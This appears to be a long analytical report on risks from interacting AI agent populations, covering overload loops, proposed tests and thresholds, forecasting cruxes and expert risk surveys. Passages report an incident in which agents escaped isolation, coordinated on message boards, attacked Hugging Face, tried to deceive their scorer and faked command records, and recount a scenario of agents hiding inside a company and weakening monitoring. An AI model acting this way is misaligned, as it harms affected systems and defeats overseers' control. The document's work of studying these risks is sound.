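If the service stops for 20 seconds, 1,600 new requests arrive, along with 800 duplicates from agents that have given up waiting. When the service restarts, the queue of 2,400 requests takes 24 seconds to clear, so every answer comes too late and every agent sends its request twice. The service now receives 160 requests a second and answers 100, so the queue grows by 60 a second and reaches 6,000 after a minute. The original fault is over, but none of the answers arrives in time even though the service is running at full capacity.

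The operator has to break the loop before the service can recover. If agents stop sending second copies, the queue shrinks by 20 requests a second, and the 6,000 waiting requests clear in five minutes. Each further minute before somebody acts adds 3,600 requests, which take three more minutes to clear, so recovery comes four minutes later.

With fewer than 50 new requests a second, even doubled traffic stays below 100, so the queue shrinks and the system recovers by itself. If a population of agents grows from 45 requests a second to 80, the system still works well day to day but can no longer recover by itself once a queue builds up, which makes the danger hard to see beforehand. If each agent that gets no answer sends five requests instead of two, for example because it tries other routes or starts helper agents, the system recovers by itself only below 20 new requests a second.

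### Could agent populations get stuck?

Agents have overloaded shared services. The outage at OpenAI on 4 July followed sustained heavy activity by agents, but OpenAI took the service offline the next day, so nobody knows whether the load would have subsided by itself.

The glove orders show a similar loop. Hospital A needed ten extra boxes for a single week, yet the orders kept growing long afterwards. Even one extra box would have started that growth, whereas a metastable system absorbs small disturbances and fails only after a large one. Metastable failures are therefore harder to find in tests, and a system may pass every test that uses a small disturbance.

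The return of OpenAI's message board is only weak evidence of a metastable failure, though it resembles one. OpenAI removed the messages and the stolen access, but the impossible tasks and the shared service remained, so agents still had the same reason and nearly the same means to build a board. The model may also have learned the habit from the earlier board, and deleting the board would not undo that. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the model began training on 11 June with access to messages that earlier models had left.

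Sceptics can fairly reply that ordinary code can relieve an overloaded service by limiting how often agents retry or by discarding requests whose senders have given up. In the example, the service would then spend all its capacity on answers that arrive in time, and it would catch up because it can answer 100 requests a second and only 80 are new. Restarting agents with empty memories is also easy. These remedies need an owner who can apply them, and they work less well when a false belief sustains the problem. If agents write a mistake into shared files and later read it as confirmation, a restarted agent will pick it up again from the files.

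Researchers can test recovery directly by removing the trigger and seeing whether the system returns to normal. They would run a population of agents at its normal load, introduce a disturbance such as a false shortage notice, and then withdraw it completely. They would leave the agents alone for many times longer than a small disturbance takes to clear, and compare them with an undisturbed copy of the population. They would repeat this with larger disturbances and heavier loads, since a system may recover from a five-second stoppage but not a 20-second one. The agents' budgets must outlast the test, or the population may appear to have recovered when its agents have only run out of budget and stopped.

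If the population stays broken, the researchers can find the loop sustaining the failure by breaking one possible link at a time. They might first block retries, then clear the shared files, then restart the agents. The step that restores the system shows which link mattered and what operators would need to be able to do in an emergency.

Du and colleagues came closest to running this test, because the killed agents rejoined and the system largely returned to normal. But they compared answers for only one minute after each recovery and killed more agents every two minutes. They also tested only crashes, which leave no false information behind.

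### Recovery times that would reassure or alarm

Average recovery time is a poor guide to catastrophe, because most recorded failures will be small. We need to know how recovery time changes with the size of the failure. The table uses invented figures to compare two cases in which small failures look the same.

| Agents affected | Median, reassuring case | Slowest 5%, reassuring case | Median, alarming case | Slowest 5%, alarming case |
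|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| 50 | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 100 minutes | 1 day |
| 500 | 20 minutes | 3 hours | 17 hours | Still open after a month |

If harm grows with both the number of agents affected and the time they stay affected, a typical failure of 500 agents does 200 times as much harm as one of five agents in the reassuring case, and about 10,000 times as much in the alarming case. Recovery from larger failures could take this much longer if a person has to check each affected agent, or if a failure that is still spreading (R above 1) reaches new agents faster than people can repair them. But large failures can also end quickly, as the Flash Crash did, and people may notice them sooner because of their size.

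Recovery times that fall into two clusters would be a warning even if the average were short. Suppose 90 of 100 large failures end within an hour, and the other ten last until somebody restarts the agents. We should expect this pattern if some disturbances push the population into a metastable state. This is another reason for a register to record why each failure stopped, including whether it stopped only because the agents' runs ended.

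The register must also include failures that haven't ended. If nine failures lasted an hour each and a tenth is still open after 30 days, the average is one hour without the open failure and at least 72.9 hours with it. Even a register of every known failure makes recovery look faster than it is, because it omits failures that nobody has noticed.

Sceptics would have strong evidence if large failures among agents from several companies regularly ended within hours without special luck. They would need many such cases, because even if 30 large failures all ended within a day, the chance that the next one doesn't could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. A single large failure that persisted for weeks after people had removed its cause, despite competent attempts to end it, would be strong evidence against the sceptics, because it would show that people can't rely on fast recovery.

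## Results that should change minds

Each measurement bears on only part of the case for danger. To see which results should change whose mind, we can write the proponents' argument as four premises, combining claims that Bisconti and colleagues, Darius and colleagues and others make separately:

1. AI agents will interact in large numbers in systems that a society depends on (scale).
2. Many of them will fail at the same time (coincidence).
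3. Failures will spread among them faster than people and safeguards correct them (spread).
4. Normal function will return too late to prevent very large and lasting harm (slow recovery).

Sceptics tend to distrust arguments with many steps. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, sceptical forecasters objected that many different things would have to go wrong for AI to cause human extinction. If each of the four premises had a 50% chance of being true and they were independent, all four would hold only 6% of the time. But coincidence and spread are two routes to a large failure, and either is enough. The argument then succeeds with probability

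0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 19%,

where 0.75 is the chance that at least one of the two routes is open. The premises are also unlikely to be independent. A society that relies on agents for essential services would find it harder to switch them off, so scale and slow recovery probably go together, which raises the total.

Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the same study, disagreed about how much an argument's length should count against its conclusion. One suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to explain how it would happen, while sceptics can point to what has happened so far. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever makes them. Both points are fair, and together they are a good reason to test the premises separately.

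### Scale

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations take time to change and are slowest to adopt new technology where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, hospitals and electricity grids will connect their agents late, and engineers will have years to learn from smaller failures elsewhere. Reid and colleagues found that few organisations were connecting agents in mid-2026, which fits this view.

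A proponent can reply that agents sometimes connect without anyone deciding they should. OpenAI meant its agents to work in isolation, and in AISI's tests an agent used public messages to invite others to collaborate. These cases show that slow adoption doesn't guarantee few interactions, but none of the agents was running anything a society depends on. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that AI may be very different from earlier technologies and that governance is urgent. That may be a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't show how fast hospitals will adopt agents, which regulators could find out by counting.

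### Coincidence

Jo and colleagues raise the best objection to this premise, which is that much of the agreement between models may only reflect how hard the questions are. Models also don't always react alike, as Wang and Saxena found with the false Eli Lilly tweet.

Chen's finding that all 67 models failed on the same mathematics problems is part of the answer, because a joint failure does harm even if the task was hard. But if pharmacists would have failed on the same tasks, replacing them with agents adds no danger of this kind. A decisive test therefore has to include both staff and agents.

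### Spread

Sceptics can point out that a short warning made agents almost immune to planted messages in Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests, and that defenders use AI too. Hugging Face first noticed the attack because language models sorted its security data and picked out the real warning signs, according to the company's account in *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack* (2026).

Wu and colleagues found that agents often continue unsafe work that another agent seems to have begun, even when they would refuse a direct request to do it.

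The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) gives the attack a less alarming label, "normal accident". But the sociologist Charles Perrow, who coined the term, used it for failures that arise when parts of a complex, tightly linked system interact in ways that nobody foresaw. He thought such accidents were inevitable in these systems, and that extra safeguards could cause new ones. A sceptic who accepts Perrow's account therefore accepts that interaction causes failures, and can dispute only how large they become.

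### Slow recovery

People can switch agents off, and share prices regained most of their losses on the afternoon of the Flash Crash. Institutions can also respond. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share security tools. But Platformer considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort, so it is weak evidence that industry can recover quickly.

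Proponents can point out that OpenAI took eight days to notice what its agents were doing, and that Bronson and colleagues describe systems that keep failing after the cause has gone. Other companies can prepare for such failures only if they hear about them. Platformer notes that OpenAI was not required to publish as much detail as it did. The argument doesn't depend on this premise when the harm is immediate, as it was when a missile system shot down a British aircraft.

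### Proposed thresholds

The table gives one measurement for each premise. The thresholds and predictions are proposals that neither proponents nor sceptics have endorsed. If a result matches one side's prediction, the other side should move towards that side's level of worry. A result between the two predictions should move neither side far.

| Premise | What to measure | Sceptics predict | Proponents predict |
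|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | The share of decisions in an essential service, such as payments or hospital supplies, that agents from several companies make without a person approving each one, at the end of 2029 | Under 1% | Over 10% |
| Coincidence | Responses to 300 new false reports and sudden shortages from agents running on a realistic mix of models. Count the cases in which over half of the agents take the same harmful action | 3 or fewer | 15 or more, and at least three times as many as among staff given the same cases |
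| Spread | 300 real failures, each replayed separately among 10,000 agents with their usual human checks. Count those that reach over 1,000 agents | None | 10 or more |
| Slow recovery | The next 60 failures that each affect at least 500 agents from several companies. Count those that last more than a day | None | 6 or more |

A good threshold is a result that the other side would find very hard to explain by luck. Suppose a sceptic thinks that over half of the agents will fail together in at most 1% of cases. If so, the chance of 15 or more such cases out of 300 is less than one in a million. If the true rate were 5%, as a proponent might expect, the chance of three or fewer would be about one in 6,000. These figures assume that the cases are independent, so different teams should write them.

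The 1,000-agent threshold for spread comes from the earlier formulas. If each affected agent passes a failure to 1.1 others on average (R = 1.1), 18% of failures, or about 54 out of 300, would reach about 1,800 of the 10,000 agents. Even if a tenth of the agents did all the spreading and R were 2, about 24 would spread widely. If none of the 300 reached 1,000 agents, that would be strong evidence that failures of the kinds tested stay contained among those agents.

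The recovery test needs 60 large failures because a smaller sample is more likely to miss a problem. If one large failure in ten lasts more than a day, there is a 4% chance that all 30 in a sample will end within a day, but only a 0.2% chance that all 60 will. Collecting 60 may take many years. If large failures are rare even when millions of agents interact, that would support the sceptics but leave the question about recovery open.

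### What one study of cruxes found

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out which results would change people's minds about AI. It recruited 11 concerned participants, all specialists or researchers with knowledge of AI, and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). The groups disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

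For eight weeks, participants read, debated online and held moderated video calls in which each had to summarise the other's views. They also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would substantially change a person's view. From about 250 ideas, the organisers chose 37 forecasting questions, nearly all of them due to be settled by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The organisers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

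A crux scored well if participants expected the answer to change their beliefs a great deal. Let *C* be the event in the question and *U* the catastrophe. The score is

P(*C*) × D(P(*U*|*C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × D(P(*U*|not *C*), P(*U*)),

where P(*U*|*C*) is the probability of catastrophe if *C* happens, and

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

measures how far a belief moves when it changes from *q* to *p*. The researchers divided this by the score for a perfect question, whose answer would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe happens.

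In one of the study's examples, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If AI does learn this by then, she will raise her estimate of a catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to about 16%. This question scores only about 2% of the maximum, but it was a good one by the study's standards.

Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the best one for the concerned group scored a median of 2.4% of the maximum, and the best one for the sceptics scored 1.2%. Both were about whether respected people in the group's own camp would change their minds. Such questions may be sensible, since a respected colleague who changes their mind has probably seen new evidence, but they don't help researchers decide what to measure. Participants differed in which questions they found informative, and the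 median score for a participant's own best question was 5.3% among the concerned and 9.5% among the sceptics.

The question that best brought the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A typical pair, one from each group, started 22.7 percentage points apart and expected the answer to reduce this to about 21.5. Nearly all of the expected reduction came from the possibility that the answer would be no, which would reassure the concerned participant. A yes would have left the pair about 30 points apart.

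The debate changed few minds. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI, so the debate probably had little effect on those three. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years. The median sceptic put the chance at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%.

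The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how people in general respond to evidence about AI. Participants spent only about ten minutes on most questions. The funder, Open Philanthropy, helped choose the concerned group. A peer-reviewed version, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

None of the 37 questions was about interacting agents. Two were about deaths or damage from "AI system(s)", which could include a group, but neither covered whether interaction had caused the harm. No later published study seems to score cruxes about interacting agents. A study that did so should probably use a lower threshold for catastrophe, because a result could greatly change someone's estimate of the probability of a $100 billion loss while barely changing their estimate for extinction.

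One of the questions, which may already be settled, was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it sought power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. OpenAI said it deactivated the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, but it hasn't published what that model cost. In 2023 the median sceptic gave this event a 5% chance and the median concerned participant 30%, so the concerned group made the better forecast if it has happened. But a yes could still leave the two groups further apart. The median sceptic expected a yes to raise their probability of catastrophe to only 0.2%, while the median concerned participant expected theirs to be 30% after a yes and 18% after a no.

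The same scoring method can show which of the four premises is most worth testing. For example, a person who gives each premise a 50% chance therefore gives the whole argument 19%.

| Premise settled | Probability if it is true | Probability if it is false | Share of maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 37.5% | 0% | 31% |
| Coincidence | 25% | 12.5% | 3% |
| Spread | 25% | 12.5% | 3% |
| Slow recovery | 37.5% | 0% | 31% |

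Settling scale or slow recovery would be about ten times as informative for this person as settling coincidence or spread, because the argument needs only one of the latter two. Most experiments so far concern coincidence and spread. They would matter more to someone who was nearly sure that one of the two was false, since the argument would then depend on the other.

### One investigator's change of view

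Ajeya Cotra was one of the three outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face. In August 2026 she listed five things she had been wrong about when she began. A sceptic can accept everything she found and still blame the attack on a containment fault at one company.

| What Cotra had expected | What she found | How a sceptic can read it |
|---|---|---|
| A few agents had escaped separately, or one agent had started several others | About 1,200 separate agents communicated, and 700 joined the attack | OpenAI connected thousands of agents to one shared service, so one fault affected many of them |
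| Reports of agents leaving notes meant summaries or stray files | Agents used several message boards and sites on the open internet | The agents had access to places where they could write |
| The agents wanted to steal answers | Most wanted to learn how to deceive the scorer | Impossible tasks and a mistaken belief about the scorer gave them a reason |
| Agents would put their own tasks first (implied) | Some risked their own tasks to help the group | Many thought that they would fail anyway |
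| Agents had made no sophisticated attempts to hide misbehaviour | About 7% of transcripts contained faked records of commands | The fakes that investigators found were small tests meant for an automated scorer |

Cotra concluded that the attack was far more serious than earlier known cases. It felt to her more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months before to an AI takeover. She thought another jump of this size might lead agents to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company, and that they would probably be capable of this within six months. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents might come to control the company, and eventually gain power over governments and armed forces that depended on AI. She warned that future groups might hide better, so there might not be another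 warning this clear.

She had read the records, so she had good evidence for changing her view of what the agents did. Her estimate of how close this came to a takeover is much weaker, because nobody has a way to measure that distance, and comparing two points can't show how much further there is to go. The attack also lacked several parts of her scenario, since the agents made little effort to hide from people and did not control OpenAI. One part does have a precedent, because later agents reused the signing key the attackers had left behind.

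Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, objects that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. This is a fair objection to claims about what the agents wanted, so it weakens Cotra's third and fourth findings. It weakens the others much less, because they rest mainly on the messages and commands the agents sent. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the agents as having built an organisation with a boss. The records of assignments support this as an account of how the agents divided their work, whatever their motives.

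The behaviour recurred, which makes it harder to blame a single containment fault. OpenAI's agents built several message boards on the shared service and also communicated through a German wiki. A sceptic can attribute all of this to OpenAI's training and security, but not the messages in AISI's tests, which OpenAI did not run. In contrast, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found no group attack. But it was looking for attacks on outside systems and could have missed agents that only exchanged messages.

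Developers other than OpenAI could help decide between the two readings by searching their logs for messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated. If two developers each found groups of at least ten agents cooperating through such messages, sceptics should stop blaming one company. If five developers searched thoroughly, planted test cases to check their methods, and still found no such groups, proponents should accept that OpenAI's set-up was probably the main cause. These thresholds are also proposals.

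Cotra's account is useful because few people publish what they believed before they saw the evidence. But she wrote down her earlier beliefs after the investigation and didn't say how confident she had been in them. If she had put the chance of a large group of cooperating agents at 30%, the discovery of one should have changed her view much less than if she had put it at 1%.

### How each side can explain away a result

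Suppose the 300 replayed failures produce 20 large outbreaks. Sceptics could say the simulated staff were slower than real ones, or that the companies involved would have fixed the fault by now. If the replays produce none, people who think the danger is serious could say the agents recognised the test and behaved well, or that next year's models will be more dangerous. Any of these replies might be correct, but people who come up with them only after seeing the result can defend almost any belief.

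Doubts about a test limit how much its result should change someone's mind. If a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that a flaw in the test would produce outbreaks even if agents were safe, outbreaks can be at most ten times as likely if agents are dangerous as if they are safe. A sceptic who put the chance of real danger at 1% before the test should therefore raise it to no more than about 9%, however many outbreaks there are.

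Both sides could state these doubts before the test, while the researchers can still change the design. Sceptics might require a realistic number of human checks, and proponents might require evidence that the agents can't tell the simulation from real work. If a side raises a new objection afterwards, others can still consider it, but they will know that side didn't raise it beforehand.

Researchers in other fields already work this way. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues) describes adversarial collaboration as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. One example, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity…* (Bowes, 2025), reports two preregistered studies, with 6,181 participants, that tested three competing hypotheses about political ideology and reluctance to change one's beliefs. The Forecasting Research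 Institute's participants mostly had to wait for events to resolve their questions, but researchers who study interacting agents can run many of the tests themselves.

The two sides also need to agree on who will judge an unclear result. In the institute's study, unclear results on a question about AI regulation would go to a panel with equal numbers of people recommended by each camp. But a panel chosen by the concerned group would judge another question, whether anyone would solve in theory the problem of making AI do what people intend. If that panel had said yes, the median concerned participant's estimate would have fallen to 2%, while the median sceptic's would have stayed at 0.10%. The sceptics may have distrusted the panel or thought the question irrelevant, and a jointly chosen panel would have ruled out the first explanation.

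Rosenberg and colleagues point out that people may agree on a question's wording but imagine different events. A person who expects dangerous AI may take "resists shutdown" to mean that an AI defeats a government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless technicality. Each should therefore estimate how likely several specific outcomes are if interaction adds a substantial risk of catastrophe, and how likely they are if it doesn't. For the replayed failures, the outcomes could be no large outbreaks, one to nine, and ten or more.

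Suppose a proponent gives these outcomes probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% if the danger is real, and 80%, 15% and 5% if it isn't. If the first outcome occurs and there are no large outbreaks, the proponent has already committed to dividing the odds of danger by four, which lowers a 40% estimate to about 14%. The proponent may still refuse to revise the estimate, but others can check whether they revise it. Someone who gives the same three probabilities in both cases has said in advance that no result would change their estimate, so they can't later cite the result as support.

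## Why published probabilities are scarce

Few people have published a probability for a catastrophe caused by interacting agents, partly because few surveys have asked for one. Hammond and colleagues noted in 2025 that other reviews of AI risk dealt mainly with individual systems. Saeri and colleagues wrote that earlier expert surveys asked mostly about AI as a whole. An overall figure doesn't show how much of the danger comes from interaction.

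### What estimates exist

Saeri and colleagues' own survey contains a direct estimate. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other experts' answers and reasons. Between September and November 2025, the experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, including "multi-agent risks", which covered conflict, collusion, cascading failures and other results of interaction. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 109 of the 272 said they knew about this one.

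MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey with the University of Queensland, has published the wording of the question. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each was to occur from a given risk between 2025 and 2030. They did this twice, once assuming that nobody would add safeguards against AI risks and once assuming that companies and governments would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

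With those efforts, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe was above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for only five. Multi-agent risks were not among the five, so their average was between 5% and 10%, or roughly 1% to 2% a year. Without new safeguards, their average was probably higher, but no more than about 20%, because the experts expected safeguards to reduce the probability for any risk by at most about ten percentage points.

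This is an estimate of what a group of specialists believed in late 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face. They may have been unusually worried, since people who choose to study a risk tend to take it seriously. Saeri and colleagues also warn that such experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The definition of catastrophe was also broad enough to include a global loss of privacy, or a power failure across several countries even if nobody died.

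An average also hides disagreement. Ten experts who all say 10% have the same average as nine who say 1% and one who says 91%. Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophe is, though most expected at least some harm.

The other estimates in the table are for AI as a whole. Saeri and colleagues cite the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the lower figures that forecasting tournaments gave for 2030. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran from 2012 to 2014.

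| Source | Event | Estimate | Is interaction separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, by 2030 | 5% to 10%, if companies and governments add safeguards | Yes, but it overlaps with other categories |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Human extinction caused by AI this century | About 3% | No |
| Forecasting tournaments | A catastrophe caused by AI by 2030, with a bar as high as 800 million deaths | 0.01% to 0.35% | No |
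| Müller and Bostrom | An existential catastrophe caused by AI | About 7% among technical researchers and 20% among philosophers of AI and similar specialists | No |

Saeri and colleagues also compared their results with a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about whether AI would cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. They report agreement to within a factor of ten, which is a loose standard because 5% would agree with anything from 0.5% to 50%.

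In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance which scenarios for an existential catastrophe they considered most likely, and 75 replied. A ranking of scenarios doesn't give the probability of any of them, because even the most likely one may be very unlikely. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke and colleagues also warn that their scenarios may overlap, and that readers should treat the results only as indications of what people find plausible.

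### Why this number in particular is missing

A lack of data explains the poor quality of the published estimates better than it explains their scarcity. Nobody has good data on the four quantities that determine how dangerous interaction is, but nobody has good data on AI catastrophes in general either, and people still publish probabilities for those. The experts in the Delphi study had no special access to the missing data, and they answered when asked.

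The lack of an agreed definition has a similar effect. During a pilot, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial bar for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some of the risks already did more than $10 billion of damage a year. With the lower bar, the correct probability for those risks would have been close to 100%. The change also left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", which a $50 billion loss would fall into. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, who collects published estimates, notes that most of them aren't directly comparable because people define the event differently. However, anyone can choose a definition and estimate the probability of the event it describes.

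A better explanation is that danger from interaction overlaps with other dangers, and people count it under those. Suppose a criminal tells a few agents to attack a power company, the agents recruit hundreds of others, and nobody can stop them. This is misuse, loss of control and a collective failure at once. Now suppose the total probability of an AI catastrophe is 10%. Catastrophes that require interaction account for 4 of those 10 percentage points, but those with no other obvious heading account for only 1. The estimated danger from interaction would then be 1% if survey respondents counted each catastrophe under its most obvious heading, and 4% if they counted every catastrophe that required interaction.

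Experts' comments to Saeri and colleagues show this happening. One expert called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. Another, writing about misalignment, expected harm from a growing population of narrow agents. A third, writing about transparency, worried that nobody would understand what 100 or 200 linked agents were doing. A fourth used the multi-agent category's number for a risk they called "ineffective alignment". *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, similarly argues that these systems transform existing risks rather than simply adding a new one. If so, the danger from interaction is the total risk with interaction minus the total risk without it, and few people have tried to estimate both.

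We also can't find the missing number by subtracting the other categories from a total, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for the combined probability. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without new safeguards. With exactly a 10% chance for each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, and 10% if all 18 described the same event. Saeri and colleagues expect the risks to be correlated.

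Some surveys accidentally leave out collective failures. *Existential risk from AI survey results* asked people who work on long-term AI risk how much of that risk comes from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. But in the glove story, each agent did what its hospital intended, and the harm came from the combination of their actions. A respondent who took the question literally would have left out any catastrophe of that kind.

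Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of similar past events whose frequency they know. Interacting agents have no obvious reference class, and the choice greatly affects the estimate. In Ahmad and Dobson's study, power cuts ten times as large were about 20 times as rare, whereas most wars and natural disasters with ten times as many deaths are three to six times as rare. Going from failures of 1,000 agents to failures of a million takes three tenfold steps. The larger failures would then be about 8,000 times as rare if agent failures resemble power cuts, but only 27 to 216 times as rare if they resemble wars and disasters. The lack of an obvious reference class is a serious obstacle to a good estimate, though other new technologies have the same problem.

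The probability of a catastrophe also depends on what people do. The experts expected pragmatic safeguards to lower the probability of one caused by misalignment from about 17% to 9%, and of one caused by competition between developers from about 17% to 7%. These figures are hard to interpret because the survey didn't specify the safeguards, so each expert may have imagined different ones. For interacting agents, a forecaster must guess both which safeguards will be used and how many companies will connect their agents. Someone who considers both guesses hopeless may reasonably decline to give a single probability, but could still give one for each of several possible futures.

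Finally, a poorly supported number can damage its author's reputation. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, regretted taking part in a survey by the research group AI Impacts because it asked about human extinction without specifying how it would happen. Anonymity seems to help, since the Delphi experts gave their numbers without having to defend them in public. But this is thin evidence that people are withholding numbers about interacting agents, and many may never have worked one out.

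Overlap is the most convincing explanation of why published estimates of this probability are scarcer than estimates for AI as a whole, because the other obstacles affect both.

### Multiplying uncertain factors

A researcher who does try to work out a number soon meets another problem. Suppose she divides the danger into three factors: the chance that a society comes to depend on interacting agents, the chance that a failure then reaches a large share of them, and the chance that recovery then takes too long to prevent a catastrophe. If all she knows is that each factor lies between 1% and 50%, the lowest possible answer is

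0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million,

and the highest is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5%.

The highest answer is 125,000 times the lowest, and a sceptic and a proponent could each pick a figure from this range without contradicting any evidence.

Choosing the middle of the range doesn't help much, because the middle can be defined in more than one way. The ordinary average of 1% and 50% is 25.5%, and three factors of that size multiply to about 1.7%. The geometric mean is about 7%, which is roughly seven times 1% and one-seventh of 50%. Three factors of that size multiply to about 0.035%, or one in 2,800, so the first estimate is nearly 50 times the second.

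Each factor measured exactly makes the range 50 times narrower. If the first turns out to be 20%, the answer must lie between 0.2 × 0.01², or one in 50,000, and 0.2 × 0.5², or 5%. The highest possible answer is now 2,500 times the lowest.

The multiplication is correct only if each factor already takes the earlier ones into account. Suppose the researcher instead estimates each event by itself and gives each a probability of 10%. If the events are independent, all three happen with a probability of 0.1%. But if dependence on agents makes a widespread failure 50% likely, and the two together make slow recovery 50% likely, the probability is

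0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%,

which is 25 times as high. If the three events always happened together, it would be 10%. It could also be lower than 0.1%. For example, a hospital that depends on agents has more reason to keep a manual ordering system, which would make slow recovery less likely where it would do most harm. If the events could never all happen together, the probability would be zero.

If we know only that each of three events has a probability between 1% and 50% by itself, the probability that all three happen could be anywhere from zero to 50%. The narrower range, from one in a million to 12.5%, comes from multiplying the three probabilities, which assumes that the events are independent.

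A common cause can create this kind of dependence. Suppose there is an even chance that the world turns out careful, in which case each of the three events has a 1% chance, or careless, in which case each has a 50% chance. Each event then has an overall probability of 25.5%, and multiplying these gives 1.7%. But the correct answer is the average of the results for the two worlds:

0.5 × 12.5% + 0.5 × 0.0001% ≈ 6.3%.

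This is almost four times as high, because in the careless world everything goes wrong together. The two results are also more useful than their average, since they show how much depends on being careful.

### Whether to publish a rough number

People who run hospitals, banks and power companies have to decide how to connect their agents even if no one publishes a probability. A company that adds no safeguards is acting as if the danger were small. A published estimate at least lets others see that assumption and dispute it.

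A rough estimate can also be good enough for a particular decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would halve the probability of a $100 billion loss. It is worth its cost, on average, if that probability is above

$10 million / (0.5 × $100 billion) = 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

An estimate of 5% would justify the safeguard even if it were 200 times too high. The range from one in a million to 12.5% would not settle whether the safeguard is justified, but it would show that the next step is to find out whether the probability is above one in 5,000. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most established risk management frameworks. Regulators who follow such a framework would not need to know whether the true figure was 10% or 20%.

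The main argument against publishing probabilities is that people tend to repeat them without their qualifications. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks 21%, if nobody added safeguards. The opening sentence of Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported this as a one-in-five chance that AI will acquire the ability to make dangerous weapons or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". That sentence leaves out the assumption about safeguards and the fact that a large financial loss would also have counted as a catastrophe. On the project's own website, MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* describes its bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", although the experts spread their points over all five levels. A reader could take a 10%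 bar to mean that one expert in ten expects a catastrophe, when it means that the experts' average probability of catastrophe is 10%.

Van Erven has a different objection, that vague talk of extinction draws attention away from more urgent problems. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that this need not exclude other work. She is right that the question deserves at least one survey. But van Erven's complaint about missing mechanisms is also fair, and a survey question about interacting agents would partly address it because it would specify a mechanism.

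A more technical objection concerns very small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that an argument for a low probability may itself be wrong. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a sceptic multiplies three small factors and arrives at one in a million. There is a 5% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, such as overlooking shared files as a way for errors to spread, and if it does, the probability of a catastrophe is 1%. Then

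P(*X*) = 0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

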